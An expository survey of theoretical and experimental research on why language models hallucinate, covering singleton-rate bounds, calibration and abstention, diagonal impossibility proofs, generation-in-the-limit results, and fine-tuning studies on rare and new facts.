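For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, chosen uniformly at random from a list and independently of every other question. The training text contains that answer with some probability and otherwise contains "I don't know" (IDK), which always counts as valid. They also assume that each answer can be written in only one way.

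The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. IDK responses count towards N but not as answers. Suppose ten examples include Einstein's birthday four times and three other people's birthdays once each. The other three examples are IDKs, of which one is about a person whose birthday appears once and two are about people whose birthdays never appear. Three questions are answered exactly once, so the singleton rate is 3/10.

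Theorem 2 in the 2025 paper then states that, with probability at least 99%, any learning algorithm produces a model with

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and IDK.

For birthdays in a fixed format, m is 364. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and 100 million training examples, the corrections are:

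2/364 ≈ 0.0055

(35 + 6 ln 10⁸)/10⁴ ≈ 0.0146

The falsehood rate must therefore be at least 0.1799 − δ, or about 18.0% for a model with no miscalibration. The second correction shrinks slowly as N grows, and with only a million examples the bound would be 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues' summary, that base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% appear once, leaves out these corrections. It also presents both percentages as shares of facts, but the singleton rate is a share of training examples and err is a share of responses, with popular questions counting more often than obscure ones.

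Kalai and colleagues' proof uses the same reversal of order as the original theorem, drawing the right answers to unseen questions only after training. Suppose the threshold rule accepts k of the 365 dates as a person's birthday. It rejects the right date with probability (365 − k)/365, and on average it accepts a wrong date with probability k/365. These probabilities add up to 1 for any k, so on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong dates, the rule is wrong half the time. Doubling this error rate, as the inequality does, gives the full missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

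This bound is much tighter for birthdays than the original one because the questions are independent. Across many independent answers, unusually lucky and unlucky guesses nearly cancel out, so the correction is 0.0055, compared with the original bound's sparsity correction of 0.82.

The bound is also nearly the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a model with δ = 0 whose falsehood rate, with probability at least 99%, is at most 0.20 − 0.20/365 + 13/10⁴, or about 20.1%. The model memorises the answers in the training data and gives them as often as real text does. On the remaining questions, it says IDK as often as real text does and otherwise picks a date at random.

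This model shows why IDK examples in the training data are not enough to prevent hallucination. An obituary gives a date of birth because its writer knows the date. A calibrated language model gives dates as often as such writers do, even for people whose birthdays were missing from its training data. More IDK examples would lower the singleton rate, but a calibrated language model would then also decline more often to answer questions whose answers it has memorised.

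### What a model gives up by abstaining

A model that always says IDK never states a falsehood. Its δ is the share of training questions that have an answer other than IDK in the training text, because the model gives IDK a probability of 1, while IDK is the response to only the remaining questions in that text. If 80% of the questions have such an answer, δ is 0.80, and the lower bound on the falsehood rate falls below zero.

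A more useful model would abstain only when it lacks the answer. Suppose 80% of the questions about each person get an answer in real text, and 25% of questions concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. The missing mass is then 80% of 25%, or 20%. The table compares three models.

| Model | Right | False | IDK | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates real text and guesses unseen birthdays | 60.1% | 19.9% | 20% | 0 |
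| Gives every birthday it has seen and otherwise abstains | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.80 |

The second model's responses match only 65% of real text, made up of 60% dates for people it has seen and 5% IDKs about people it has not. The other 35% is its miscalibration, δ. Yet it is clearly the best of the three models for someone who wants to know birthdays, because the miscalibration comes from two improvements. It says IDK where writers give dates it never learned, and it gives dates it has learned where writers sometimes say IDK.

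The first two models have learned the same birthdays, and both could report 100% confidence in each date they have memorised and 1/365 in any guess about the others. These figures are perfectly calibrated in the forecaster's sense. The second model is also behaviourally calibrated for any threshold of at least 1/365. Calibration in the theorem therefore means fidelity to the training text, and a model can lose it by abstaining honestly even though its confidence remains exactly right. The 2026 paper's remark that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated" refers to calibration in the theorem's sense.

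In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two properties by calling a mismatch between a model's samples and a specified distribution *probabilistic* miscalibration, and a mismatch between confidence and correctness *semantic* miscalibration. They treat confident hallucination as a failure of calibration and want developers to train for better calibration. This need not contradict the theorem, because a developer could improve semantic calibration while giving up some probabilistic calibration.

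Confidence calibration does not guarantee truthful answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, give each answer 0% confidence, and have no calibration error. A model that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would have the largest possible calibration error.

Das and Srivastava's result that almost all unseen statements are false concerns models without prompts. In the version with prompts, "I don't know" is a valid reply to every question, including those that never appeared in training, so a model can respond to something new without guessing.

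Real models cannot separate their right answers from their wrong ones as well as the second model in the table does. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Its confidence is well calibrated but often similar for right and wrong answers, so reducing its hallucination rate to 5% through abstention means discarding 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would keep only 36 of its 75 right answers.

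### Other sources of error

A model may fail the Is-It-Valid test because some facts are rare, but also because it is the wrong kind of model for its task. A trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If the valid endings are "her mind" and "his mind" and both prompts are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

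Kalai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK to a similar problem, because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and found one D. More reasoning would not help a model read a securely encrypted message without the key, because the message has a definite content but no feasible computation can recover it.

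Errors can also come from distribution shift, a mismatch between training and use. For example, the question "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training text, and some models may get it wrong. Post-training reduces some of the errors that base models copy from their training data, such as conspiracy theories.

### Do the assumptions resemble real questions?

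Kalai and colleagues call the arbitrary-facts setting "stylized", and its least realistic assumption is that answers are uniformly random. A person's name and profession, for example, can be strong clues to their nationality. The general inequality holds without uniform answers, but it becomes weak when a model can guess well.

Suppose a model could narrow each unseen birthday to two equally likely dates. If it were calibrated, it would guess wrong half the time, so a missing mass of 20% would produce a falsehood rate of 10%. But the inequality would set almost no minimum for that rate. Its test draws errors from all 364 wrong dates, and the threshold rule would correctly reject 363 of them, so err_iiv would be close to zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions, which gives an error rate of one half when a model cannot tell two options apart. However,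 that bound requires exactly one valid response, which excludes IDK.

People can also state a fact in many ways, but the theorem allows only one wording. Kalai and colleagues reply that more wordings may lead to even more hallucinations. They don't prove this, and varied responses can weaken the inequality. For example, a request for a biography might have thousands of valid responses. If the same collection of prompts includes birthday questions with 364 errors each, the ratio |V|/|E| exceeds 1 and the bound gives no information. We can avoid this by applying the theorem to birthday questions separately, but the result then covers only those questions.

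The theorem also assumes that users ask the questions found in the training data, in the same proportions. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and again expect higher error rates when the assumption fails. That is plausible if users ask about obscure people or unfamiliar problems, but if they mostly ask about celebrities, the falsehood rate could be well below the singleton rate of the training data.

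Sorting responses into right, wrong and IDK also loses information. A biography with one false statement counts as an error, so a model that gets each fact right 99% of the time, independently, would get about 18% of 20-fact biographies wrong. "Sometime in autumn" may be a better reply than a guessed date or IDK, but the theorem doesn't account for such partial answers. It also doesn't account for a question about phones whose author meant landlines but didn't indicate this in the prompt.

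In the blog post *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, Russ Abbott objects that OpenAI's explanation confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. Pretraining does reward likely text rather than truth as such, but the inequality doesn't depend on confusing the two. It assumes that all real text is true, so a perfect imitation would also be truthful, and then shows that a model with limited data cannot imitate the text well enough to avoid falsehoods.

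Liu and colleagues raise a different concern, that better calibration and abstention can suppress false outputs without correcting what the model has learned about the world. In the birthday example, a model that abstains on unseen birthdays has learned no more about them than one that guesses. If a model has learned a wrong date and is confident in it, abstaining only when uncertain will not prevent the mistake.

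## Is there a proof that no language model can avoid hallucinating?

Under the theorems on rare facts, a model can still avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration. Other proofs do not involve calibration, and people often cite them to show that no language model can avoid hallucinating. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, calls hallucination "an inevitable feature of any learning system operating over open-ended domains".

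None of these proofs rules out a model that answers some questions correctly and declines the rest. Some count every failure to give the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Others show that a model cannot both avoid all falsehoods and be able to state every truth.

### A set of questions on which every listed model fails

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that accepts any question, always finishes and returns one answer. A second function, f, gives the one correct answer to each question. By the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its answer differs from f's on at least one of the infinitely many possible questions. The wrong answer need not be plausible.

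The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We list the models and the questions, and fill in a table with each model's answers. In this small example, the answers are single digits.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 1 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 7 | **9** |
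| Truth (f) | 5 | 3 | 0 |

We define the correct answers by adding 1 to each digit on the diagonal, with 9 becoming 0. Model 0 is then wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1 and model 2 on question 2. The same method works for an infinite list, as long as a program can produce it. One such list contains every model that runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. According to Xu and colleagues, this includes all language models proposed so far.

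More training does not help, because each model gets a separate row for every stage of its training. Model i after j examples goes in row (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j, so model 2 after three examples is in row 18. A trained model's answers depend on examples that come from f, so we must fix those examples before we use the model's row. We always have, because a model's row number is never smaller than the number of examples it was trained on. When we choose the true answer to question 18, we have already fixed the answers to questions 0 to 17, and the model in row 18 was trained on only the first three.

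A small change to the construction makes every model fail infinitely often. We choose the true answer to question 18 to differ from the answers in rows 0 to 18, and in general the true answer to question n to differ from the answers in rows 0 to n. (The answers must now be longer strings, because there are only ten digits to choose from.) The model in row 18 is then wrong on question 18 and every later question.

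*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that choose their answers at random and to questions with several right answers. Its proof leaves the model's most probable answer out of the set of right answers.

### Why the diagonal argument does not settle the matter

Xu and colleagues prove that any list of models fails in some possible world, since the proof chooses the truth after seeing the models' answers. They conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of the real one, but the theorem does not show that the models fail in our world. The function f is also computable, so some program outside the list answers every question correctly. And because real models limit prompt length, they accept only finitely many prompts, so an impossibly large table could in principle hold a right answer to each.

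The argument is stronger when the truth is fixed in advance and hard to compute. For example, no program that always finishes can correctly decide, for every pair of statements in first-order logic, whether one follows from the other. Time limits also matter for tasks such as Xu and colleagues' example of listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet, which for n = 50 means writing about 10¹⁵ strings.

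These limits do not force a model to state falsehoods. A model could spend an hour looking for a logical proof, answer "yes" if it found one, and otherwise say "I don't know." It would leave many questions unanswered but would never be wrong. If a model ran out of time while listing strings, its answer would be incomplete. Xu and colleagues define that as a hallucination, but it is not a plausible falsehood.

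Xu and colleagues accept that a model that abstains from every question never hallucinates, but argue that a model that answers any question outside its training data "will hallucinate in some formal world". That world need not match the real one. If a model works out that 3 + 8 is 11 without having seen the sum, its answer is wrong only in a world where the truth is defined by a different computable function, such as one that gives 12, and that function is not addition. They also accept that their theorem about individual models does not apply when a model has a source of information about the truth other than training examples, such as a database.

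### Unavoidable errors can be very rare

A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still almost never give a wrong answer. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly fails on infinitely many, but it gives a wrong answer only about one time in a million.

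Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove both parts of their title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first show that a single truth function can make every computable model fail infinitely often, which strengthens the negative result. No program can compute that function, since such a program would be a model without errors. They then prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of an error as small as we like, whatever the truth is and however often users ask each question. This result requires correct training answers, and training questions from the same distribution as the users' questions.

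Their method is rote memorisation. The model stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty string for any other question. It can therefore fail only on new questions, and the probability that the next question is new shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. Suzuki and colleagues count the empty string as a hallucination. If we count it as an abstention instead, the model never outputs a false answer, and more data let it answer more questions.

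The guarantee requires far more data than anyone could collect. With a 27-character alphabet and questions of up to 20 characters, their formula calls for more than 10³⁰ examples, and they show that no method can do much better without further assumptions. They use memorisation to argue that when a real model hallucinates too often, the cause is its data or its algorithm rather than the limit proved by a diagonal argument. They do not propose it as a practical method. Their argument is consistent with the theorems on rare facts, which concern training sets of realistic size, where much may be missing. The guarantee also fails if users deliberately look for questions that the model gets wrong.

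### Writing valid statements without knowing all the rules

A different group of proofs starts from a game introduced in *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024). A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, which we can think of as the set of true statements. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known list, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the generator must write one that the opponent has not yet revealed. It wins if, after some finite point, everything it writes belongs to the chosen language. It is never told whether its earlier outputs did.

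For example, suppose the strings are integers and the list contains every set of the form "i and all higher integers", plus the set of all integers. Once the opponent has revealed 7, 5 and 12, the generator can safely write 13, because every set on the list that contains 12 also contains 13.

The generator can win without knowing which set the opponent picked. If the opponent reveals 5, 6, 7 and so on, the set may start at 5, or it may include 4, which hasn't appeared yet. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 studied the harder task of identifying the set from examples, and found it impossible for most interesting infinite lists. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable list, meaning one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

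Their method discards any language that lacks one of the revealed strings. A remaining language is "critical" if it is a subset of every remaining language before it on the list. At step t, the generator outputs a new string from the last critical language among the first t. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays so. Any critical language further down the list is then a subset of the true one, so the generator's outputs are valid. However, these subsets may keep shrinking, and the generator may end up producing only a tiny part of the true language.

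### The trade-off between validity and breadth

In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas asked whether a generator can avoid this narrowing. They call a generator consistent if it eventually cannot produce any invalid string, and say it has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string absent from its training data. They proved that if examples are not enough to identify the language, no generator in a large class can have both properties. The class includes every model that writes one token at a time, even if it can call other software. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), by the same researchers, extends the result to all generators.

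Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, prove a similar result using the integer example:

1. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if the set started at 0. A generator that avoids invalid outputs must eventually stop writing negative numbers.
2. The opponent then reveals −1, followed by 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the generator stops writing numbers below −1.
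3. The opponent reveals −2 and continues in the same way for ever.

The opponent eventually reveals every integer, so the true set is all the integers. But the generator has stopped writing lower numbers at infinitely many stages, so it never reaches a point after which it can always write every valid number. If it had not stopped at one of those stages, the opponent could have kept revealing only numbers from the smaller set, and the generator would have gone on writing invalid ones. Charikar and Pabbaraju's version holds even if the generator is allowed a finite number of errors.

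Consistency and breadth are both much stricter requirements than anything users need. A model is inconsistent if it could produce even one false string, however improbable, so the theorem does not give a minimum falsehood rate. Ordinary language models give every string a nonzero probability, so they are inconsistent by definition unless something cuts off their unlikely outputs. Breadth requires a model to be able to state every truth it has not been shown. Allowing it to miss a finite number of truths makes the task only slightly easier.

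The proof also requires full breadth at a single moment, after a finite number of examples. A generator that keeps receiving examples can widen its range. Once −7 appears, for instance, it can safely write −6. Kleinberg and Wei's *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) therefore counts everything a generator ever writes, and finds that a generator can eventually write only valid strings and still cover a positive fraction of the language. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), the largest fraction that can be guaranteed for countable lists is one half. The generator cannot do better in the worst case because it is not allowed to repeat strings that the opponent has already revealed.

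A generator that covers half of the language on average can still miss long stretches of it. The conflict between validity and breadth returns if the generator must also cover a fair share of every long stretch. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) still treats how much breadth a valid generator can achieve as the central question.

Allowing rare errors can greatly increase the share of a language that a generator is guaranteed to cover. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, let a generator err forever, provided that the share of its outputs that are errors approaches zero. For example, a generator that errs only on outputs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 errors in its first million outputs. The benefit is greatest when the opponent permanently withholds most of the language. If the opponent reveals only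 1% of the language, the best known guarantee for a generator that must eventually stop erring is 0.5% coverage. With rare errors allowed, the guaranteed coverage approaches 100% as the revealed share approaches zero.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to proving a minimum falsehood rate that does not depend on calibration. For any error rate above zero, such as 30%, it constructs a collection of languages for which some generator can achieve that rate but none can guarantee a lower one. These collections are uncountable, so even an infinite numbered list could not include all their languages. The languages that computer programs can recognise are countable, so the result does not apply to them. The result also assumes that the generator writes something at every step, so it cannot abstain.

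### How labelled falsehoods help

In all these games, the generator receives only valid strings. In the integer example, labelling 0 as valid and −1 as invalid would show that the set starts at 0, so the generator could produce all of it. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with labelled examples of both kinds, a generator can achieve consistency and breadth for any countable list.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found the same contrast for a detector that must decide whether a model ever states falsehoods. Detection from true examples alone is exactly as hard as identifying the language, and so usually impossible, but labelled true and false examples make it possible for every countable list. They present this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. But in their setup the detector eventually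 receives a label for every possible statement, and the theorem sets no limit on how many labels it needs before its verdict becomes reliable. For arbitrary facts that number could be very large, since a label on one stranger's birthday gives no information about another's.

### A system that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their system uses a database to answer certain questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. It outputs "IDK" for everything else, so it never hallucinates as long as the database is correct.

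The diagonal argument still formally applies to this system, because we can define a truth function that disagrees with it. But on a question outside the database, the disagreement only means that the system said IDK when an answer existed. On 3 + 8, the function would have to give an answer other than 11, which would be wrong. The system avoids the argument's conclusion because its builders already knew the rules of arithmetic and did not have to work out from examples which of all computable functions was the true one.

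The system is also consistent in Kalavasis and colleagues' sense, and its calculator can produce an endless supply of new true statements. But it lacks breadth, since it cannot state a birthday that is missing from its database, and it is not calibrated.

The system's users would lose much more than calibration, because it cannot draft a letter, summarise a report or explain why gold has the symbol Au unless someone has stored the explanation. It proves that a program can avoid falsehoods by abstaining, but it does not show how useful a language model could remain if it did the same.

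The table counts IDK as a valid reply.

| Result | Main assumptions | What it rules out | Does abstention escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | The model learns only from question-answer examples, and the truth could be any computable function | A model that is right on every question, whatever the truth | Yes, if the model abstains on every question it has not seen |
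| Undecidable problems (Xu and colleagues) | The truth is fixed, but no program can compute all of it | A model that answers every question correctly | Yes |
| Validity against breadth (Kalavasis and colleagues) | The model sees only true examples, which are not enough to identify the language | A model that cannot state a falsehood but can state every unseen truth | Yes, at the cost of breadth |
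| Minimum error rates (Panigrahi and colleagues) | The collection of languages is uncountable, and the generator must always write something | A guaranteed error rate below a set level | Yes, but the rules of the game forbid it |
| Limits on detection (Karbasi and colleagues) | The detector sees only true examples, which are not enough to identify the language | A detector that eventually reaches the right verdict on any model | No, but labelled falsehoods do |

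## Do experiments confirm the link between rare facts, calibration and falsehood?

The theorems on rare facts give a numerical minimum for the falsehood rate, so they are easier to compare with trained models than the impossibility proofs are. Experiments can show whether models roughly meet a theorem's assumptions and whether their falsehood rates are close to its minimum, though they cannot refute the theorem itself. In small models with artificial training data, falsehoods rise with the share of facts that appear only once, and making a model less calibrated can reduce them. There is less evidence from large models, and most of it is indirect.

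### Film facts and a two-word model

Miao and Kearns (first released in 2025, published in February 2026) began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training statement listed six items from the film database IMDb: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model learned from 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 without a prompt. To control the monofact rate, Miao and Kearns varied how many copies of each fact were in the population they sampled for training data. They drew the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, which can make a few facts very common while most stay rare.

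As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the falsehood rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the falsehood rate is the monofact rate minus miscalibration and a sampling correction, so it requires a slope of 1, twice the observed slope, only if miscalibration stays constant. In these models, miscalibration rose with the monofact rate. With 10,000 statements and a 1% chance of failure, the sampling correction is about 0.06. At a monofact rate of 100%, the falsehood rate and miscalibration must therefore add up to at least about 0.94, so a falsehood rate of 50% is possible if miscalibration is at least about 0.44.

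The miscalibration probably comes from copying. If every training statement is a monofact, the Good-Turing estimate implies that nearly every fresh statement would contain a fact absent from the training data. Yet about half of the bigram models' statements were true, and presumably most of those were copied from the training data. Models that look back over more items memorise better, and Miao and Kearns found that they state fewer falsehoods.

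These results fit the theorem, but they don't isolate its mechanism. If two films have the same director, a bigram model can splice their statements together, starting with one film's cast and finishing with the other's genre and year. Because the sample size was fixed, a higher monofact rate also meant more distinct statements and so more opportunities to splice. Some of the rise in falsehoods may therefore have occurred because the model was too simple for its task. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not check the inequality strictly, because the numerical relationship between the three quantities varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

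Miao and Kearns also propose a version of the bound for cases where the true distribution is unknown. It replaces miscalibration with a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from the training sample. This version fails for a model that only repeats its training statements, each as often as it appears in the sample. Such a model states no falsehoods, but the bound would require them at about the monofact rate. The experimental results don't depend on this formula, because Miao and Kearns knew the true distribution and calculated miscalibration from it.

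### Making a model miscalibrated on purpose

A model whose falsehood rate is well below the monofact rate must be miscalibrated, so Miao and Kearns tried to reduce falsehoods by adding miscalibration. Their method, upweighting, repeats some training examples. Suppose B and C each follow A once in a bigram model's training data, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2 after A. Repeating the example with B raises B's probability to 2/3 and lowers C's to 1/3. Repeating both examples leaves both probabilities at 1/2. In the film experiments, upweighting 312 of 5,000 statements halved the falsehood rate in some cases, while upweighting all of them changed nothing.

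Copying every document in a training set would reduce the counted monofact rate to zero, but it would not add any of the missing facts. The monofact rate in the bound therefore has to be calculated from the original sample, and upweighting does not change that rate.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four pretrained models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They measured the falsehood rate when the models wrote freely and, separately, the accuracy when the models completed prompts about a particular person, such as one asking for a birthday.

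For the main test, Miao and Kearns trained the model T5-Small on data with a monofact rate of 27.65%. Two thirds of the way through training, they began repeating a randomly chosen 5% of the examples ten times. The falsehood rate fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. Accuracy on prompts ended near its level before the repetition began, which they describe as no loss of accuracy. Without the repetition, the falsehood rate stayed higher but accuracy kept improving, so the repetition left the model less accurate than it would otherwise have been.

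Late upweighting also reduced falsehoods in T5-Large but increased them in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. Early upweighting reduced the GPT-2 models' falsehoods by only 8 to 10% and made little difference to the T5 models' final rates. Upweighting at both stages helped none of the four models. Miao and Kearns suggest, but did not test, that the difference comes from architecture, because T5 has a component that reads text in both directions, while GPT-2 reads only from left to right. Most current chatbots share GPT-2's left-to-right design, so the 40% reduction is a poor guide to what upweighting would do for them.

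### Fewer falsehoods or fewer subjects?

Much of the improvement in T5-Small could come from the model writing more often about the people whose biographies were repeated. After the intervention, the training data contains ten copies each of 500 examples and one copy each of the other 9,500, so the repeated examples make up just over a third of it. If the model writes about people in the same proportions, gets the repeated biographies right, and errs as often as before on everyone else, its falsehood rate would fall by about 34%.

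Miao and Kearns similarly argue that upweighting makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so that less of its output concerns uncertain ones. They warn that the model may favour the repeated facts in free writing, and compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. The stalled accuracy on prompts also suggests that the model's output narrowed, since a model that had learned more facts should have answered more prompts correctly. Counting how many different people the model wrote about before and after the intervention would test this more directly.

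Narrowing might be acceptable in a program that chooses its own subjects, but chatbot users ask about whatever they like. A model that mostly writes about 500 people is no more reliable when someone asks about anyone else.

Giving every fact more weight can have the opposite effect. Guo and Li trained a network with 15,145 parameters, one per fact, to distinguish facts from non-facts. When they gave all the facts more weight relative to the non-facts, the network accepted many more falsehoods. This result is compatible with Miao and Kearns's, because they favoured a few facts over the others and measured what a model wrote rather than what it accepted.

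### Rare facts and scientific discovery

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the effect of monofacts in two larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (about 20 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 12B (about 12 billion). In the materials task, a model had to name an exact material from a list of chemical elements, some required properties and a description of the crystal's geometry that did not identify the atoms. The test materials first appeared in a public database after the models' knowledge cut-offs, so a right answer counted as a discovery.

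The researchers fine-tuned the models on sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0% to 100%. With 16 attempts per problem, gpt-oss-20b's discovery rate rose from 21.3% at the lowest monofact rate to 27.8% at the highest. To check whether more varied training data could explain the increase, they always drew 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements, and discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. This control addresses the extra variety that complicates the film experiment, but only for discoveries.

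The monofact rate's effect on falsehoods depended on where the test problems came from. On unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, discoveries and falsehoods both increased with the monofact rate, as the theory predicts. On the later materials, 98 to 99% of the model's output was new at every monofact rate, so more monofacts could not raise that share much, and falsehoods fell as discoveries increased. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to text from the training distribution. However, a developer cannot assume that training data with fewer rare facts will produce fewer falsehoods when users ask about something outside that distribution.

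Training on the same data for three or five passes instead of one removed the link between monofacts and discoveries. With the extra passes, calibration error rose with the monofact rate. This is consistent with a theorem in the paper that sets a lower bound on discoveries, since the bound falls as miscalibration grows. However, Uzunoglu and colleagues measured confidence calibration, using expected calibration error, while the theorem uses generative calibration.

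The study uses real scientific records, but it does not test Kalai and Vempala's bound on a model's full training data. The researchers set the monofact rates only in the fine-tuning sets and did not measure how often the relevant facts appeared in pretraining. In the materials task, they counted a combination of elements as a monofact if it appeared once, even though one combination can cover several materials, as hydrogen and oxygen do with water and hydrogen peroxide. They also counted an answer as false if it differed from the recorded material, even if it might have met all the requirements.

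### How models learn facts and start guessing

The theorem assumes a calibrated model, and experiments that follow models through training show where this assumption can fail. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies. Their standard model, with 44 million parameters, first learned general statistics, such as how common each university was. Its performance then stalled at the level of an ideal model that knew nothing about individuals, for a time almost proportional to the number of people in the data. After that, it began to connect people with their details.

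As soon as it did so, it also began to make incorrect predictions about people it had never seen. It was less confident about them than about people in its training data, but still overconfident. A calibrated model would have used the general statistics. Its guesses about a detail with many possible values would still usually have been wrong, but its low confidence would have indicated this. Miscalibration therefore does not necessarily reduce falsehoods, and here it made the model's confidence a less reliable sign of them.

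Fine-tuning can determine how a model guesses. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On new questions, the model tended to choose the right letter when the subject was familiar, but its predictions came closer to half B and half C as the subject became less familiar.

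Kang and colleagues explain this as a "blind guess". When a model cannot work out the answers to some training examples, it can reduce its loss by matching how often each answer occurs in those examples, as a base model does with unknown birthdays. Developers can therefore change the guess by changing the responses in those examples, for instance to "I don't know".

### When new facts damage old ones

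Fine-tuning can also cause errors about facts that a model already knew, which the bound does not cover. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this in Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times and called a fact unknown if it never gave the right answer. During fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell. They summarised the effect with a linear equation:

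accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set, and accuracy is in percent. Suppose half the training set is known and half is unknown. If the model has learned only the known half, the equation predicts an accuracy of about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown half too, the prediction falls to 36.4%.

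The damage was worst when all the training facts were unknown. Accuracy was 37.5% when the researchers stopped training at the best point, but 25.8% when they continued until the model had learned every example. On the questions the model had originally known best, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Stopping early avoided most of the harm because the model had not yet learned many of the new facts, so it is useful for teaching a style of answering but not for adding knowledge.

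Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a way to add facts with much less damage. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. With ordinary fine-tuning of the smallest model, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 points. With self-distillation, it dropped by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Self-distillation penalises a model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself:

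total loss = prediction loss + λ × distance from the earlier copy's probabilities

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Updating only the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, also protected old facts. But the model then learned only about 1% of the new ones.

Kaplan and colleagues looked for the cause of the damage by teaching the model which countries a million invented places were in. When the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. When the names were random identifiers, it fell by at most 4 points, although the model learned just as many facts. This is strong evidence against the idea that the model loses old facts because it lacks room for new ones. It also counts against the idea that the model forgets because it is learning to answer regardless of what it knows, since both versions trained it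 to do that equally. The model apparently stores similar names in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make it more likely to say that Milan is in Greece too. The model's blind guesses in Kang and colleagues' work are a separate effect, because they occur on questions the model never knew how to answer.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, point to attention instead. As their models learned new facts about people, attention shifted away from the name in a question and towards the words around it. Limiting changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors. However, Zucchet and colleagues found stable attention patterns in their models and reproduced similar forgetting in a toy network without attention. Attention may therefore contribute to the problem in some models without being necessary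 for it.

The mix of new and known facts also matters. Dang and colleagues found that a small set of new facts did much more damage when the training data contained no known facts of the same type, such as other people's university majors. Adding known facts at the end of training largely repaired the damage. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model fine-tuned only on them.

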